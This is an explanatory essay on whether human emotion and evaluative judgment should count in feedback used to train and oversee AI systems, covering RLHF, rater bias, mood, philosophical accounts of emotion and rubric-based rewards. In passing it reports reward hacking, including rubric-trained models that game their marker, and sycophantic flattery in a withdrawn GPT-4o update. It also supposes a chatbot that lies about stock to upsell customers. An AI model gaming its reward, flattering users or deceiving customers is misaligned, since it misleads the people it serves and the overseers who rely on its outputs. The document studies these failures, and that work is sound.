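# Whether emotional and evaluative signals belong in the feedback used to train and oversee AI systems

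## What emotional and evaluative feedback is

In AI development, human feedback is any reaction from a person that a developer can use to judge or improve a system. Companies pay people to produce some of it, mostly as ratings. Much more comes unprompted from chatbot users, who correct the chatbot, thank it, click hearts, repeat themselves and lose their temper. Developers use these reactions to train systems and to judge whether a system is fit for release, so they must decide which reactions should count and whether the emotion in them should count.

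Suppose a customer is buying running shoes through a shop's chatbot and types this:

> "No, I said size 9. That's the third time, this is hopeless."

"Size 9" is a correction because it states what the customer wanted. "No" is a verdict that the last answer was wrong. "That's the third time" indicates how much the error matters, since a mistake repeated after two corrections is worse than a slip. These kinds of feedback are seldom easy to separate in real complaints. "This is hopeless", for example, expresses exasperation but may also be a verdict on the whole chatbot rather than on its last answer.

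The customer's exasperation is an example of *affect*, a person's feeling or its expression, such as pleasure, anger, warmth or unease. *Evaluative feedback* is a judgment that what the system did was good or bad, with or without emotion. A *plain correction* is an unemotional statement of what was wrong or what to do instead, which here would be "No, I said size 9."

If the customer is still angry about missing a train that morning, part of the exasperation is *incidental emotion*, a feeling caused by something other than the output being judged. The words on the screen would look the same whatever the cause.

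*Implicit feedback* is a reaction that the person did not give as a rating, such as a frown, a thank-you or a repeated request. The whole shoe message is implicit in this sense, because the customer never clicked a thumbs-down. Papers use the term differently. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024) counts "thank you!" and "that's wrong" as explicit, since the user refers directly to the quality of the answer. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) adopts the same categories but calls such remarks implicit. The wider sense of "implicit" suits designers better, because they have to handle every reaction that isn't a score.

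Implicit feedback doesn't always contain visible feeling. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) describes a user who asked a chatbot for phone wallpaper design prompts, got a list, and then repeated the request with the word "Best" added. The user was evidently dissatisfied but gave no hint of what to fix. Even dissatisfaction can be hard to identify. According to *Toward More Accurate and Generalizable Evaluation Metrics for Task-Oriented Dialogs* (2023), rephrased requests usually mean friction, but people who are happily narrowing down a search also send a series of similar requests, and the paper's scoring model could not reliably distinguish the two.

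The labels researchers use determine how much of the shoe message they record. Don-Yehiya and her co-authors hand-labelled a sample of real conversations with chatbots. After filtering, 77 of the remaining 223 conversations contained feedback, with 101 instances in all. The labels were repeating or rephrasing (37 instances), asking for clarification (24), pointing out an error with a correction (18), pointing out an error without one (13), and positive feedback (9). The shoe message would fall under error with correction. None of the labels covers feeling, because the categories had to be readable from the text without "complex subjective interpretation". Liu and colleagues allow each message only one label, and a correction takes priority over a repetition when both apply. The shoe message's label would therefore record neither the third attempt nor the exasperation.

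*WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses a richer scheme, with nine labels for satisfaction and nine for dissatisfaction, and a message can have several. The shoe message would get at least two, "Revision", which covers repeated requests, and "Negative Feedback", which covers expressions of dissatisfaction, frustration, annoyance or anger. In hand-labelled conversations, Revision made up 50.36% of the dissatisfaction labels, factual error 18.55% and Negative Feedback 9.64%. Negative Feedback includes both a calm "I'm not satisfied with this" and a string of insults, so the last figure isn't the share of angry users. The label combines the user's verdict with their feeling, which a designer would want to record separately.

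### How feedback reaches a system

The best-known method is *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number called the reward, and changes so that the number goes up. A designer usually writes the rule for the reward in advance, but nobody knows how to write such a rule for a good answer to an arbitrary question. In RLHF, people instead define the objective through their feedback and refine it as training proceeds (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2023).

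In the usual procedure for a language model, a *rater* (a person employed to judge outputs under written instructions) sees two answers to the same request and picks the better one. The developer gathers many such choices and uses them to train a *reward model*, a second model that takes in a request and an answer and outputs a single number predicting how people would judge that answer. The developer then trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, generally with a penalty that keeps it from becoming too different from the model it was before this training.

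The reward model learns from comparisons by way of a simple formula. If r(A) and r(B) are its scores for two answers, the predicted chance that a rater picks A is

exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))).

Equal scores give each option a 50% chance of being chosen. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring option's chance to about 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the raters' choices as closely as possible.

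In the shoe shop example, a rater might see one answer that offers size 9 and another that offers size 8, and pick the first. The record contains only that choice, without any correction, count of attempts or exasperation. If the size 9 answer was also friendlier, the record doesn't show whether the rater chose it for the size or the friendliness. *Credit assignment* is the problem of working out which part of the behaviour a piece of feedback refers to. Kaufmann and colleagues note that comparisons carry little information per label and that reward models trained on them can attach reward to the wrong feature. Feedback on single steps is easier to learn from, but tedious for people to give.

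The score is also a *proxy*, a measurable signal used in place of what one cares about. The RLHF Book's *Human Preferences for RLHF* describes human signals as an indirect metric for the target reward, and the reward model's prediction of those signals is more indirect still. A system can exploit this gap through *reward hacking*, which means raising the reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. The survey's examples include game-playing agents that quit a game early to avoid losing points. A chatbot is more likely to fail through *sycophancy*, telling users what pleases them rather than what is accurate or good for them. The choice of signals matters in practice. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, because the update made it flatter its users.

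Users' own reactions can replace raters' choices. Shi and colleagues searched real conversations for signs of dissatisfaction and had GPT-4 summarise what the user wanted. In one version of their dataset, the answer that provoked the complaint became the rejected half of a pair, and a new answer, written using the summary, became the preferred half. The shoe customer's exasperation would help identify the bad answer, but the pair would record only which answer was preferred, though the summary might preserve the reason.

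Feedback can also reach a system as text, as it does in every conversation. The shoe message, including its exasperation, becomes part of the chatbot's input and shapes the next answer without any training. Developers can also turn such text into training data. *When Life Gives You Lemons, Make Cherryade* (2022) used two models to do this. One classified whether a person was satisfied with a reply, and the other used the person's written complaint to turn a bad reply into a better one.

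It is not clear that the wording of a complaint adds much to the bare verdict that an answer was poor. Liu and colleagues collected answers that had drawn negative feedback and had GPT-4o-mini write replacements. In one condition it was given only the original request, and in the other it was also given the poor answer and the user's complaint. They then trained smaller models on the replacements. The results below are for one of these models, Vicuna-7b, using conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats.

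| Vicuna-7b | MT-Bench (80 short questions) | WildBench (longer, harder requests) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 6.09 | 26.0 |
| Trained on replacements written without the complaint | 6.38 | 27.97 |
| Trained on replacements written with the complaint | 6.86 | 23.38 |

Training on the complaints helped the model on the short questions but left it worse on the harder set than no training. Liu and colleagues hypothesize that WildBench requests are already well specified, so a model trained to guess at unspoken wishes may follow clear instructions less closely. They did not separate the effect of the complaints' tone from that of their content.

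People also check a system outside the training loop. This is *oversight*, and it includes release decisions and monitoring in use. An employee of the shoe shop tries a new version of the chatbot, feels uneasy about how it treats angry customers, and asks for a delay. A manager reads forty messages like the one about size 9 and switches back to the old version. Neither action changes a reward. But an act of oversight can also become training feedback. Kaufmann and colleagues list emergency stops among the types of feedback. When someone halts a robot to prevent harm, a developer can later treat the halt as weak evidence about what the robot should have been doing.

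### A correction is also a verdict

A correction is evaluative even without praise or blame. If the customer had left out the emotion and the "No" and written only "Size 9," the customer would still be ranking size 9 above whatever the chatbot offered.

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) puts this into mathematics. The paper treats comparisons, demonstrations and corrections alike as choices from a set of options, made by a person who tends to pick whatever scores higher on a reward that the machine cannot see. Take someone who pushes a robot off its planned path. The formalism reads the push as a statement that

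r(path after this push) ≥ r(path after any other push).

"Any other push" includes no push, which leaves the original path unchanged. So the corrected path scores at least as high as the original, and the person has evaluated both without praise or blame. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that the paper proposes this reading of corrections without testing it. The logic hardly needs a test, but it doesn't show whether real people correct machines consistently enough for the inequality to hold.

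The same is largely true of ordinary language. In *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020) had people teach a partner in an online game by sending chat messages, and scored the sentiment of each message. "Keep it up excellent" scored +17. "Top left would have been better" also scored +17, though it expresses no warmth and the positive score applies to the move the partner should have made. "I think Yellow is bad" scored −16. These scores mostly reflect evaluation rather than emotion, even though the method is called sentiment analysis.

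Feedback can also express emotion without stating a verdict. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) sorts feedback by whether the person intends to evaluate, instruct or describe, or has no intent. Its example of feedback without intent is someone who grimaces while a household robot cleans the furniture badly.

A dispute over emotional and evaluative signals therefore involves two separate questions, whether to exclude emotion and whether to exclude evaluation. Removing the emotion from the shoe message leaves "No, I said size 9", which still shows that the chatbot was wrong. To remove the evaluation as well, a designer would have to reduce the message to a bare entry such as "customer's shoe size: 9", which no longer shows that the chatbot made a mistake. A reason to exclude emotion, such as that moods vary from day to day,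 is not by itself a reason to exclude evaluation.

### Three answers

A designer can exclude the exasperation itself as noise, use it directly as reward, or treat it as evidence that needs interpretation.

Excluding affect means that the shop's records keep the wrong size and the right one but leave out "this is hopeless". Don-Yehiya and colleagues use labels that already have this effect, although they chose them so that different people could apply them consistently and took no position against emotion. Applying the same policy to paid raters means instructing them to judge the answer and set their feelings aside.

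Using affect directly means turning the feeling into a number and training the system to increase that number. Metz and colleagues describe the simplest version, a sentiment classifier that converts a message into −1, 0 or +1. The shoe message would presumably score −1, which would count against the chatbot's last answer. A heart or a warm thank-you would score +1.

Interpreting affect means asking what would explain it. Sumers and colleagues split each message into a sentiment and a target, which is what the sentiment is about, and look for the preferences that best account for all the messages so far. In their model, the sentiment equals the sum of the teacher's preferences for the features in question, plus a random error. In the shop example, three complaints about size and none about colour would suggest that this customer cares a great deal about size. The exasperation would raise that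 estimate, unless there was reason to think it came from the missed train.

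## The arguments for and against keeping emotion in feedback

The case for keeping the exasperation in the shoe message depends on whether a designer can learn anything from it that "No, I said size 9" leaves out, and whether a calmer kind of feedback would work as well. The case against is that the exasperation misleads more than it informs.

### What an emotion contains

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum argues in *Emotions as Judgments of Value and Importance* that an emotion is a judgment that something outside our control matters greatly to our own life. She rejects the view that emotions are blind forces that push people around and have no connection with what they think.

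Nussbaum's account of anger is the most useful one here. To be angry, a person must believe that someone has damaged them or something close to them, that the damage is significant, that the culprit acted willingly, and that punishment would be right. If the person gives up one of these beliefs, the anger should change or fade. Nussbaum was angry with the flight attendants on her flight home to her dying mother because they smiled as if everything were normal. Her anger passed when she realised they had meant no offence.

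If Nussbaum is right, a designer can infer from a customer's anger at an answer that the customer thinks it did real damage and was more than an innocent mistake.

Her critics think she goes too far in equating emotion with judgment. Philosophy Talk's *Emotions, Judgments, and Mattering* points out that being angry feels like something, and doubts that judging oneself wronged could simply be an episode of anger. *Emotions are not mere judgments* objects that she plays down the feeling itself. But the designer's inference needs only the weaker claim that nobody gets angry without believing they were wronged, which would make anger a sign of that belief. If people can also judge themselves wronged and stay calm, a calm message doesn't show that the customer thought the error was trivial.

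The belief behind anger can also be false. Nussbaum was angry with the doctors and with herself, and she remarks that grief can lead people to look for someone to blame without any evidence that anyone is at fault. A customer's anger is therefore evidence of what the customer believes happened, and a designer still has to check that belief against what the chatbot did.

Nussbaum leaves moods out of her account when they have no object, and gives irritation as an example. The psychologists Schwarz and Clore (2003) make the same distinction in *Mood as Information*, where they write that we are "in" a bad mood but angry "about" something. Her argument therefore supports keeping anger at the answer, but not the general irritability of someone who has had a bad morning.

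### How much an error matters

Nussbaum holds that emotions reflect how much something matters to the person who feels them. She grieved for her mother because she was her own mother, not because she ranked her above other mothers. A wrong shoe size may seem like a minor error to the shop's designer, but not to a customer with a race the next morning. The comparisons used in RLHF lose this information because they record only which answer the rater picked.

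One reply is to ask people to rate severity on a scale, perhaps from 1 (a nuisance) to 5 (lost money or damaged health), with a written example for each point so that all raters use roughly the same standard. The scale would also catch errors that upset nobody. A patient who trusts a chatbot's wrong dosage will be content with the answer, but a pharmacist would rate it a 5. For paid raters, the scale seems better than emotion.

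A rating scale works less well for customers. They complain without being given one, and only some will fill in a pop-up that asks for a score. Whoever wrote the scale also decided in advance what counts as serious, and probably didn't include having a race the next morning. A written reason such as "I'm running tomorrow" would fill that gap better than anger, which shows that something matters without showing what. But a customer in a hurry may not think to write it. Their exasperation then gives the shop a reason to ask. The fact that this was their third attempt is also a reason to ask, and it would remain even if the shop removed all emotion from the feedback.

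### Objections that a person cannot yet put into words

Developers turned to human feedback partly because people can often judge what they cannot explain. The RLHF Book speaks of the "often inexpressible nature of an individual's preferences", and Manning's *The Nature of Preferences*, a book chapter on RLHF, gives the example of choosing the better of two poems. If a developer insists on a written reason, a rater who has none must either drop the objection or invent one. Invented reasons are a real danger, because a developer who trained on one would be fixing the wrong fault. Schwarz and Clore warn readers to be somewhat skeptical of the introspections that led to their own research, and cite work from 1977 on how poorly people report their own mental processes.

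However, this argument supports collecting verdicts without reasons, which don't require emotion. A rater can calmly prefer one poem to another without being able to say why. Emotion adds something only when the person hasn't reached a verdict yet.

Suppose an employee testing the shoe shop's chatbot reads a polite, accurate reply to a customer who wanted a refund, and feels uneasy. She can't name a fault, so she would have to enter the lowest severity score and leave the box for reasons empty. Twenty conversations later, she notices that the chatbot always brings up an exchange before it mentions refunds. The score and the written reason would both have missed this problem, at least when she first felt uneasy.

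A feeling with no stated object is also the easiest kind to misread. According to Schwarz and Clore, people who evaluate something implicitly ask themselves "How do I feel about this?", and may mistake a feeling they already had for a response to it. The uneasy employee may have slept badly. Her unease justifies reading more conversations, but not marking this one down.

### Mistakes and wrongs

Another argument for keeping emotion is that people react differently to a mistake and to a wrong, even when the damage is the same. The philosopher P. F. Strawson gives the classic statement of this in *Freedom and Resentment* (1963). If someone treads on my hand by accident while trying to help me, he writes, it may hurt as much as if they had done it in contempt, but in the second case I will feel a resentment I wouldn't feel in the first. Philosophers after Strawson call resentment and gratitude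 reactive attitudes. *Attitudes, Reactive* (Mason, 2013) describes these as responses to the good, ill or indifferent will that people show one another.

Strawson sorts excuses by how they affect resentment. "He didn't mean to" and "He was pushed" leave the person a proper target for resentment in general, but show that this injury didn't come from ill will. "He's only a child" exempts the person from the ordinary demand for goodwill, temporarily or altogether. The Open University explains in its course notes on the lecture that we then take what Strawson calls the objective attitude, which cannot include the full range of reactive feelings.

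Suppose the shop's chatbot wrongly tells two customers that size 9 is sold out, and both buy a more expensive pair. In the first case, the chatbot was using an outdated stock list. In the second, it had learned in training to sell more expensive shoes. Both customers lost the same amount of money, so a severity scale would give the two cases the same score, and the plain correction, "size 9 is in stock", would also be the same. But the first case requires a new stock list, while the second requires changes to the training.

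A customer who suspects the second explanation is likely to be resentful, and a designer would want to know that. But the customer doesn't have to express the resentment emotionally. "It lied to me about the stock" contains everything the designer needs, even when written coldly. A written reason is more useful here than a raw measure of anger, since someone may be just as furious about a stale stock list. It fails when the form offers only "incorrect" and "unhelpful", or when a filter meant to remove emotional language also removes "it lied to me", which is an evaluation even though accusations often look like outbursts.

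It is far from obvious that a chatbot has good or ill will. If it has neither, it is like the people towards whom Strawson thinks resentment is out of place. The resentment can still be useful evidence, because a company built the chatbot and chose what to reward. Even if the customer is angry with the wrong party, they may be right that somebody put sales first.

Strawson also notes that sometimes the injury lies mainly or entirely in the attitude shown, as in an insult or deliberate rudeness. Suppose the chatbot answers, "As I have already explained, size 9 is in stock." The fact is correct and the customer gets the shoes, so a plain correction would have nothing to fix. If the tone is a fault, the evidence is how people react to it. A written reason, such as "it was condescending", would still be a report of that reaction. A policy of ignoring feelings altogether would miss this kind of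 fault.

### Moods, temperaments and charm

The first argument for excluding emotion is that feelings unrelated to what is being judged can affect the judgment. In their first experiment, Schwarz and Clore had students sit in a soundproofed room, write about a happy or a sad event, and then rate their satisfaction with life. The experimenters told some of them that the room had made earlier students tense and depressed. Sad memories lowered the ratings, but much less among students who could blame the room for how they felt.

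In the second experiment, interviewers telephoned people on sunny and rainy days. Those called on sunny days reported more satisfaction with their lives, unless the interviewer had first casually asked about the weather. In both experiments, drawing attention to the source of the feeling affected only people in a low mood. The samples were small, with 61 undergraduates in the first experiment and 84 people in the second, according to the abstract of the original paper, *Mood, misattribution, and judgments of well-being*.

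The weather result now looks doubtful. The research blog Data Colada calls the reported effect enormous, at 1.7 points on a ten-point scale, and cites a 2014 analysis of about a million Americans that found no effect of weather on life satisfaction, even on unseasonable days. *The Arithmetic of Emotion*, a review, describes several other experiments that support the broader claim that mood affects judgment.

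In some of those experiments, people in a better mood gave lower ratings. People rated funny film clips higher after a film that put them in a bad mood than after one that put them in a good mood. In another study, people who had spent time in a pleasant room rated their lives as a whole higher but their own housing lower, presumably because it seemed worse by comparison. A developer therefore cannot correct for mood by subtracting a fixed amount from cheerful people's ratings. A rater who has just read five terrible answers might judge the sixth either more harshly or more kindly.

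Mood may also affect how carefully people judge. Schwarz and Clore describe an experiment in which researchers put people in a happy or sad mood and gave them strong or weak arguments. The sad participants thought the arguments through and the happy ones did not, although the researchers had expected sadness to interfere. Schwarz and Clore say others have often replicated this result, but they call the work on mood and thinking style more controversial than the work on mood and evaluation. If the result holds for raters, an answer that cheers them up could also make them less likely to notice its flaws.

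People also differ in how much emotion they show. There is little direct evidence on how this affects feedback to chatbots, although *How weather impacts expressed sentiment in Russia* mentions an earlier finding that people in hot climates are more expressive than people in cold ones. In a made-up example of the risk, 70 out of 100 customers want short answers and 30 want long ones, and all are equally annoyed when they get the wrong kind. The 70 are reserved and write "a bit long, thanks", which a sentiment classifier scores as −1. The 30 write "USELESS!!!", which it scores as −3. Long answers then get a total score of −70 and short answers get −90, so training would favour long answers although most customers want short ones.

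The shop could compare each message with the same person's usual tone, if it had enough of their past messages. But this would also discount someone who complains a lot because the chatbot keeps failing them. Differences between people also affect a severity scale, since some give fives more freely than others. Written examples for each point on the scale reduce this problem, but there are no such examples for exclamation marks.

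Charm is a different problem because the feeling it produces is about the answer, so there is no unrelated cause, such as a missed train, for raters to discount. Schwarz and Clore (2007) note that things that are easy to take in feel pleasant, and that people can base judgments on that feeling. Raters may therefore prefer a smooth answer to a clumsy one that is more accurate. According to the university lecture *Preference Annotation & RLHF* (2025), if raters systematically prefer polite or long answers, the reward model will too.

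### Noise and bias

Moods and charm both distort ratings, but collecting more ratings helps with only one of them. Suppose that people rate answers according to this invented formula:

rating = quality + 0.5 × pleasantness + mood

The designer wants to measure quality, but the rating also includes half of the answer's pleasantness score, plus mood. Mood averages zero, with a standard deviation of 3 points. Answer A has quality 8 and pleasantness 2, so its expected rating is 8 + 1 = 9. Answer B has quality 7 and pleasantness 6, so its expected rating is 7 + 3 = 10, which is higher than A's even though B is the worse answer.

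The average of n ratings has a standard error of 3/√n, which is its typical distance from the expected rating. The results below assume that moods follow a bell curve and that each rating comes from a different person.

| Ratings per answer | Standard error of each average | Chance that B averages higher than A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 59% |
| 25 | 0.6 | 88% |
| 100 | 0.3 | 99% |

Mood is noise in this example. It raises some ratings and lowers others, so averaging a hundred ratings largely cancels it out. Pleasantness is a bias because it shifts every rating of B in the same direction, and averaging doesn't remove it. Averaging therefore makes the better answer less likely to come out ahead than it was with a single rating each, when it had a 41% chance.

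Direct comparisons don't help either. If the same person rates both answers in the same mood, mood shifts both ratings by the same amount, so it cancels out and B wins every comparison by exactly one point.

To correct the bias, the designer has to control for pleasantness. One way is to rewrite A in B's manner, which raises A's pleasantness to 6 and its expected rating to 11, so that it beats B. Another is to estimate how much pleasantness adds to ratings and subtract that amount.

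Mood can also bias the ratings. If the shop collects all its ratings of A during a delivery strike, the average mood might be −2 instead of zero. A's expected rating would then fall to 7, and collecting more ratings that week would not correct the error.

A common argument for excluding emotion is that feelings vary from day to day. This argument is weaker when a developer can average thousands of ratings than when a chatbot adjusts to one customer after a single angry message. For a developer with plenty of data, feelings that consistently bias ratings in the same direction are a more serious concern, because averaging doesn't remove that bias.

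### Whose judgment the feedback stands for

The example assumed that the designer doesn't value pleasantness, but a shop reasonably might, because a friendly assistant has some value to both the shop and its customers. Whether the half point is an error depends on what the ratings are for, and developers often don't say.

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles that raters can play. Under *extension*, raters try to answer as the designers would. Under *evidence*, they help the designers learn a fact or what a community thinks. Under *authority*, they have a right to decide, as representatives of the public. Coyne writes about paid raters, but the same distinction helps settle which reactions from customers should count.

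Coyne's example of extension is InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained with RLHF. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning it to their own preferences, and they marked down job applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. In this role, a rater's delight or irritation matters only if the designer would share it. If the designer doesn't want charming responses to be favored, a rater who favors one for its charm has made an error, and the designer can overrule it. Customers' feelings don't fit this role, because a customer who loses patience isn't trying to predict what the designer would say.

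When raters supply evidence about a fact, their feelings are useful only to the extent that they track that fact. A customer's annoyance at being told to take fewer tablets is weak evidence about the right dose, but a pharmacist's alarm is stronger evidence because the pharmacist knows about medicines.

Offensiveness is different because, Coyne argues, it depends on what a community believes or values, so developers have to find out how the community sees it. If people take offence at "As I have already explained", their offence is direct evidence that the phrase is offensive, and filtering it out would discard what developers are trying to measure. Coyne adds that developers shouldn't treat disagreement as error here, and should record the share of people who object instead of a simple yes or no. They also need a representative sample, and the customers who happen to complain aren't one.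 Even here, mood is still noise, and an expressive minority can still distort the result.

The treatment of emotion changes again when a developer gives a panel of raters the power to decide. An angry voter's vote counts as much as a calm one's, whatever caused the anger. By the same reasoning, the developer cannot discard panel members' choices because they seem upset. Coyne holds that overriding raters who deviate destroys the independence on which their authority rests. But if the panel decides by majority vote, which Coyne treats as a natural starting point, members who feel strongly still get only one vote each.

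Coyne thinks that raters can have this authority only if they are a random or representative selection of the public and the developer has agreed to be bound by their decisions. Hearts and angry messages meet neither condition, because they come from whoever feels like sending them and the company decides what to do with them. If a company trains a chatbot on hearts and then announces that its users chose the chatbot's personality, it is doing something close to what Coyne calls "responsibility laundering", in which responsibility appears to move to other people while the company keeps control.

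Coyne's conditions are for decisions that affect everyone. A customer who asks the chatbot to stop being chirpy in their own conversation surely doesn't need to be representative of other customers.

In the invented example, the four possibilities come out like this:

| What the ratings are for | Whose reactions count | Is the half point for pleasantness an error? |
|---|---|---|
| Extending the designer's judgment | Raters who judge as the designer would | Yes, unless the designer wants pleasantness to count that much |
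| Evidence about a fact | People who know the subject | Yes |
| Evidence about a community's preferences | A representative sample of the community | Not if the designer wants to know what people like |
| Authority to decide | A random or representative group | The group decides |

Trouble starts when a developer mixes the roles without noticing. InstructGPT's raters had to make sure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". Coyne points out that a rater couldn't tell from this whether to apply company policy, community standards or their own view. The rater also wouldn't have known whether to act on feeling charmed or to resist it.

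Coyne's remedy is to split feedback by subject and choose a role for each. The company should mostly decide whether its chatbot sounds excited or neutral, because no fact settles the question and the company has a legitimate interest in how its product talks, though raters may know things about customers' tastes that the company doesn't. The community should decide whether a tone is culturally appropriate. For the shoe shop, the customer is the best source on their own size, a sample of customers can show whether a phrase is condescending, and the shop can decide how cheerful its assistant should be.

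The separate judgments still have to be combined into one reward. Coyne admits that the framework doesn't set how much each should count, and suggests asking whether that decision, too, should be made by the designers, settled by evidence or made by a representative body. The weights can determine whether A or B wins. B scores four points higher on pleasantness and one point lower on quality, so it wins whenever a point of pleasantness counts for more than a quarter of a point of quality.

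## Asking raters for judgement without emotion

A developer who wants raters' judgments without their feelings can write guidelines, ask for comparisons instead of scores, split the verdict into named criteria, or let a program do the checking. All four methods keep evaluation, but to different degrees. Methods that give raters little room to express feelings also make it harder for them to raise objections that the developer didn't foresee.

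### Written guidelines

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes rater guidelines as intricate documents with many corner cases and priorities. The developer and the company that supplies the raters agree on them before work begins, and calibration takes up the first weeks of a typical six-week contract.

The shoe shop might instruct raters to put accuracy about stock above friendliness and to ignore how cheerful an answer sounds. Raters would still judge the whole answer, so they could object to a condescending phrase that the guidelines don't cover. But raters can follow the instruction to ignore cheerfulness only if they notice when cheerfulness has affected them. Lambert also warns that developers often wouldn't think to address some biases, including the one behind sycophancy, in the criteria they give raters.

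*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested how well raters separate facts from tone. One group of online workers checked each answer for ten kinds of error, such as factual mistakes, repetition and going off topic. Another group gave the same answers an overall score from 1 to 5. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score most, and factual mistakes lowered it far less. Training a model on those overall scores would therefore penalise factual mistakes only lightly compared with refusals.

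The researchers asked workers for a separate yes or no on each kind of error, not for how an answer made them feel, but its tone still changed what they took to be true. The researchers had added a hidden instruction that made the models answer either "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively" or cautiously, and they checked 300 examples for each kind of error themselves. The workers generally missed factual errors, but they missed more in assertive answers and fewer in cautious ones. They also reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer there.

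In another check, workers rated some answers that a model had written for a different request. They marked these answers as less factual, even though they had been told to judge facts in absolute terms, which should have made the mismatch irrelevant. They had probably formed a low opinion of each answer as a whole and let it affect their other ratings.

Hosking and colleagues treated their own judgements as correct, and the models they used are now old. They expect that trained raters with precise instructions and several examples would do better. Adding more workers of the same kind would not help, because the errors come from a shared bias rather than random noise.

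There is less evidence about raters' moods. In interviews for *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations* (2023), a study of people labelling misogynistic tweets, one worker said that on a day when they felt "I hate how sensitive the whole world is today", they might choose "non-hate speech". Another said that labelling hate speech made them walk away from the computer every half hour or so. The first worker describes a mood unrelated to what they are judging, while the second describes distress caused by it, which a developer might want to know about.

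*Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) proposes a system that assigns labelling work according to mood and fatigue. It assumes, without measuring, that workers are 6% more accurate for each extra point of mood on a ten-point scale. Some experiments do link pleasant moods to better work on online tasks such as finding information. However, Schwarz and Clore described happy people as less careful with weak arguments, so a developer shouldn't assume that cheerful raters are good at spotting a fluent but wrong answer.

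### Comparing two answers

Asking raters which of two answers is better removes differences in how they use a scale. A strict rater who would give the answers 2 and 3 makes the same choice as a generous one who would give them 4 and 5. A mood that affects both ratings equally doesn't change the choice either.

Once emotion is removed, only a ranking remains. Lambert points out that the winning answer may still be wrong, since it only had to beat the alternative. The ranking also omits severity, even when raters supply it. Some early work on RLHF let people rate how strongly they preferred an answer on an eight-point scale, then reduced each rating to a win or a loss to train the reward model.

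Comparison preserves judgments that raters can't explain. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *JudgmentBench* with 51 lawyers and 30 realistic legal tasks. For each task, they had Claude Opus 4.6 write drafts at three levels of quality by telling it how deep, precise and nuanced to be. The lawyers compared pairs of drafts on some tasks, and on others scored each draft against a *rubric*, a list of explicit criteria that legal experts had written for that task.

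| | Comparing drafts | Scoring with the rubric |
|---|---|---|
| How often one lawyer's judgments favoured the draft from the higher level | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Rank correlation with the intended order, after pooling lawyers | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Median time per judgment | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes |

A coin toss would score 50% on the first measure and about zero on the second. Pooling helps comparisons so much because individual lawyers' mistakes partly cancel. It helps the rubric little because drafts from different levels got the same mark on about three-quarters of its criteria.

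But the better drafts also tended to be longer. The researchers ran 300 further comparisons in which they reversed which draft was longer, and estimated that length was associated with about 66% of the lawyers' above-chance preference for the better drafts. Yang and colleagues don't simply call this a bias, because careful legal work may need more words to deal with exceptions. The rubrics may also have poorly matched the qualities the researchers varied. The result is still a warning that lawyers who can reward persuasive force without having to define it can reward length in the same way.

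Replacing the lawyer with a language model doesn't remove the problem. According to *SoK* (2026), a review of methods for grading legal answers, models that compare two answers are biased by the answers' length and order.

### Rubrics

Most recent work on rubrics uses a language model as the marker. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey of the field, explain that the most finely divided rubrics ask "whether" an answer meets a criterion and never "how much". The marker's yes-or-no decisions then become a reward. In Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), *Rubrics as Rewards*, the basic formula is

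reward = (sum of the weights of the criteria met) / (sum of all the weights).

They give essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and the avoidance of common pitfalls 0.9. A rubric for the shoe shop might look like this:

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| States correctly whether size 9 is in stock | 1.0 |
| Gives a delivery date | 0.7 |
| Mentions free returns | 0.3 |
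| Avoids pushing a more expensive pair | 0.9 |

An answer that meets every criterion except the one about returns scores 2.6/2.9, or about 0.90. "As I have already explained, size 9 is in stock and will arrive on Friday" and a courteous version both get that score. By excluding the marker's reaction to charm, the rubric also excludes the customer's reaction to rudeness. Chen and colleagues report research that treats this as a structural problem, because telling judges what to attend to also permits them to ignore everything else.

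The shop could add a criterion about condescension, but somebody first has to notice the problem. A complaint from an offended customer is a good way to learn of it. Emotion can therefore help a developer write a rubric even if it plays no part in the scoring.

Rubrics do have advantages as rewards. Gunjal and colleagues had language models write 7 to 20 criteria for each question, guided by reference answers, and trained a small model on the resulting rewards. Compared with training on a single score from 1 to 10, their best method improved results by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by doctors, and by 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. A fixed list of generic criteria, such as "response is concise", did worse than criteria written for each question.

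Their best method showed the marker all the criteria and asked for one overall score, rather than using the formula, so the rubric guided a general impression instead of replacing it. The HealthBench gain needs some caution because GPT-4o-mini, which marked the test, had also supplied the rewards in training. The multiple-choice gain is smaller but less exposed to this problem.

Later work at the same company, Scale AI, showed how much the marker matters. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models with GPT-4o-mini as the marker and had three stronger models recheck its decisions. On medical questions, all three rejected 39% of the newly credited criteria early in training and 65% by the end. The marker had often given credit when an answer met only half of a two-part requirement or only implied a claim. With a better marker,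 the rejected share stayed between 15% and 21%.

The rubric was still unsafe to optimise, even with a good marker. The researchers compared the model before and after training on medical questions with the better marker. Judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions. Without the rubric, the same three judges preferred the original model on 78.4%. On seven-point scales, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

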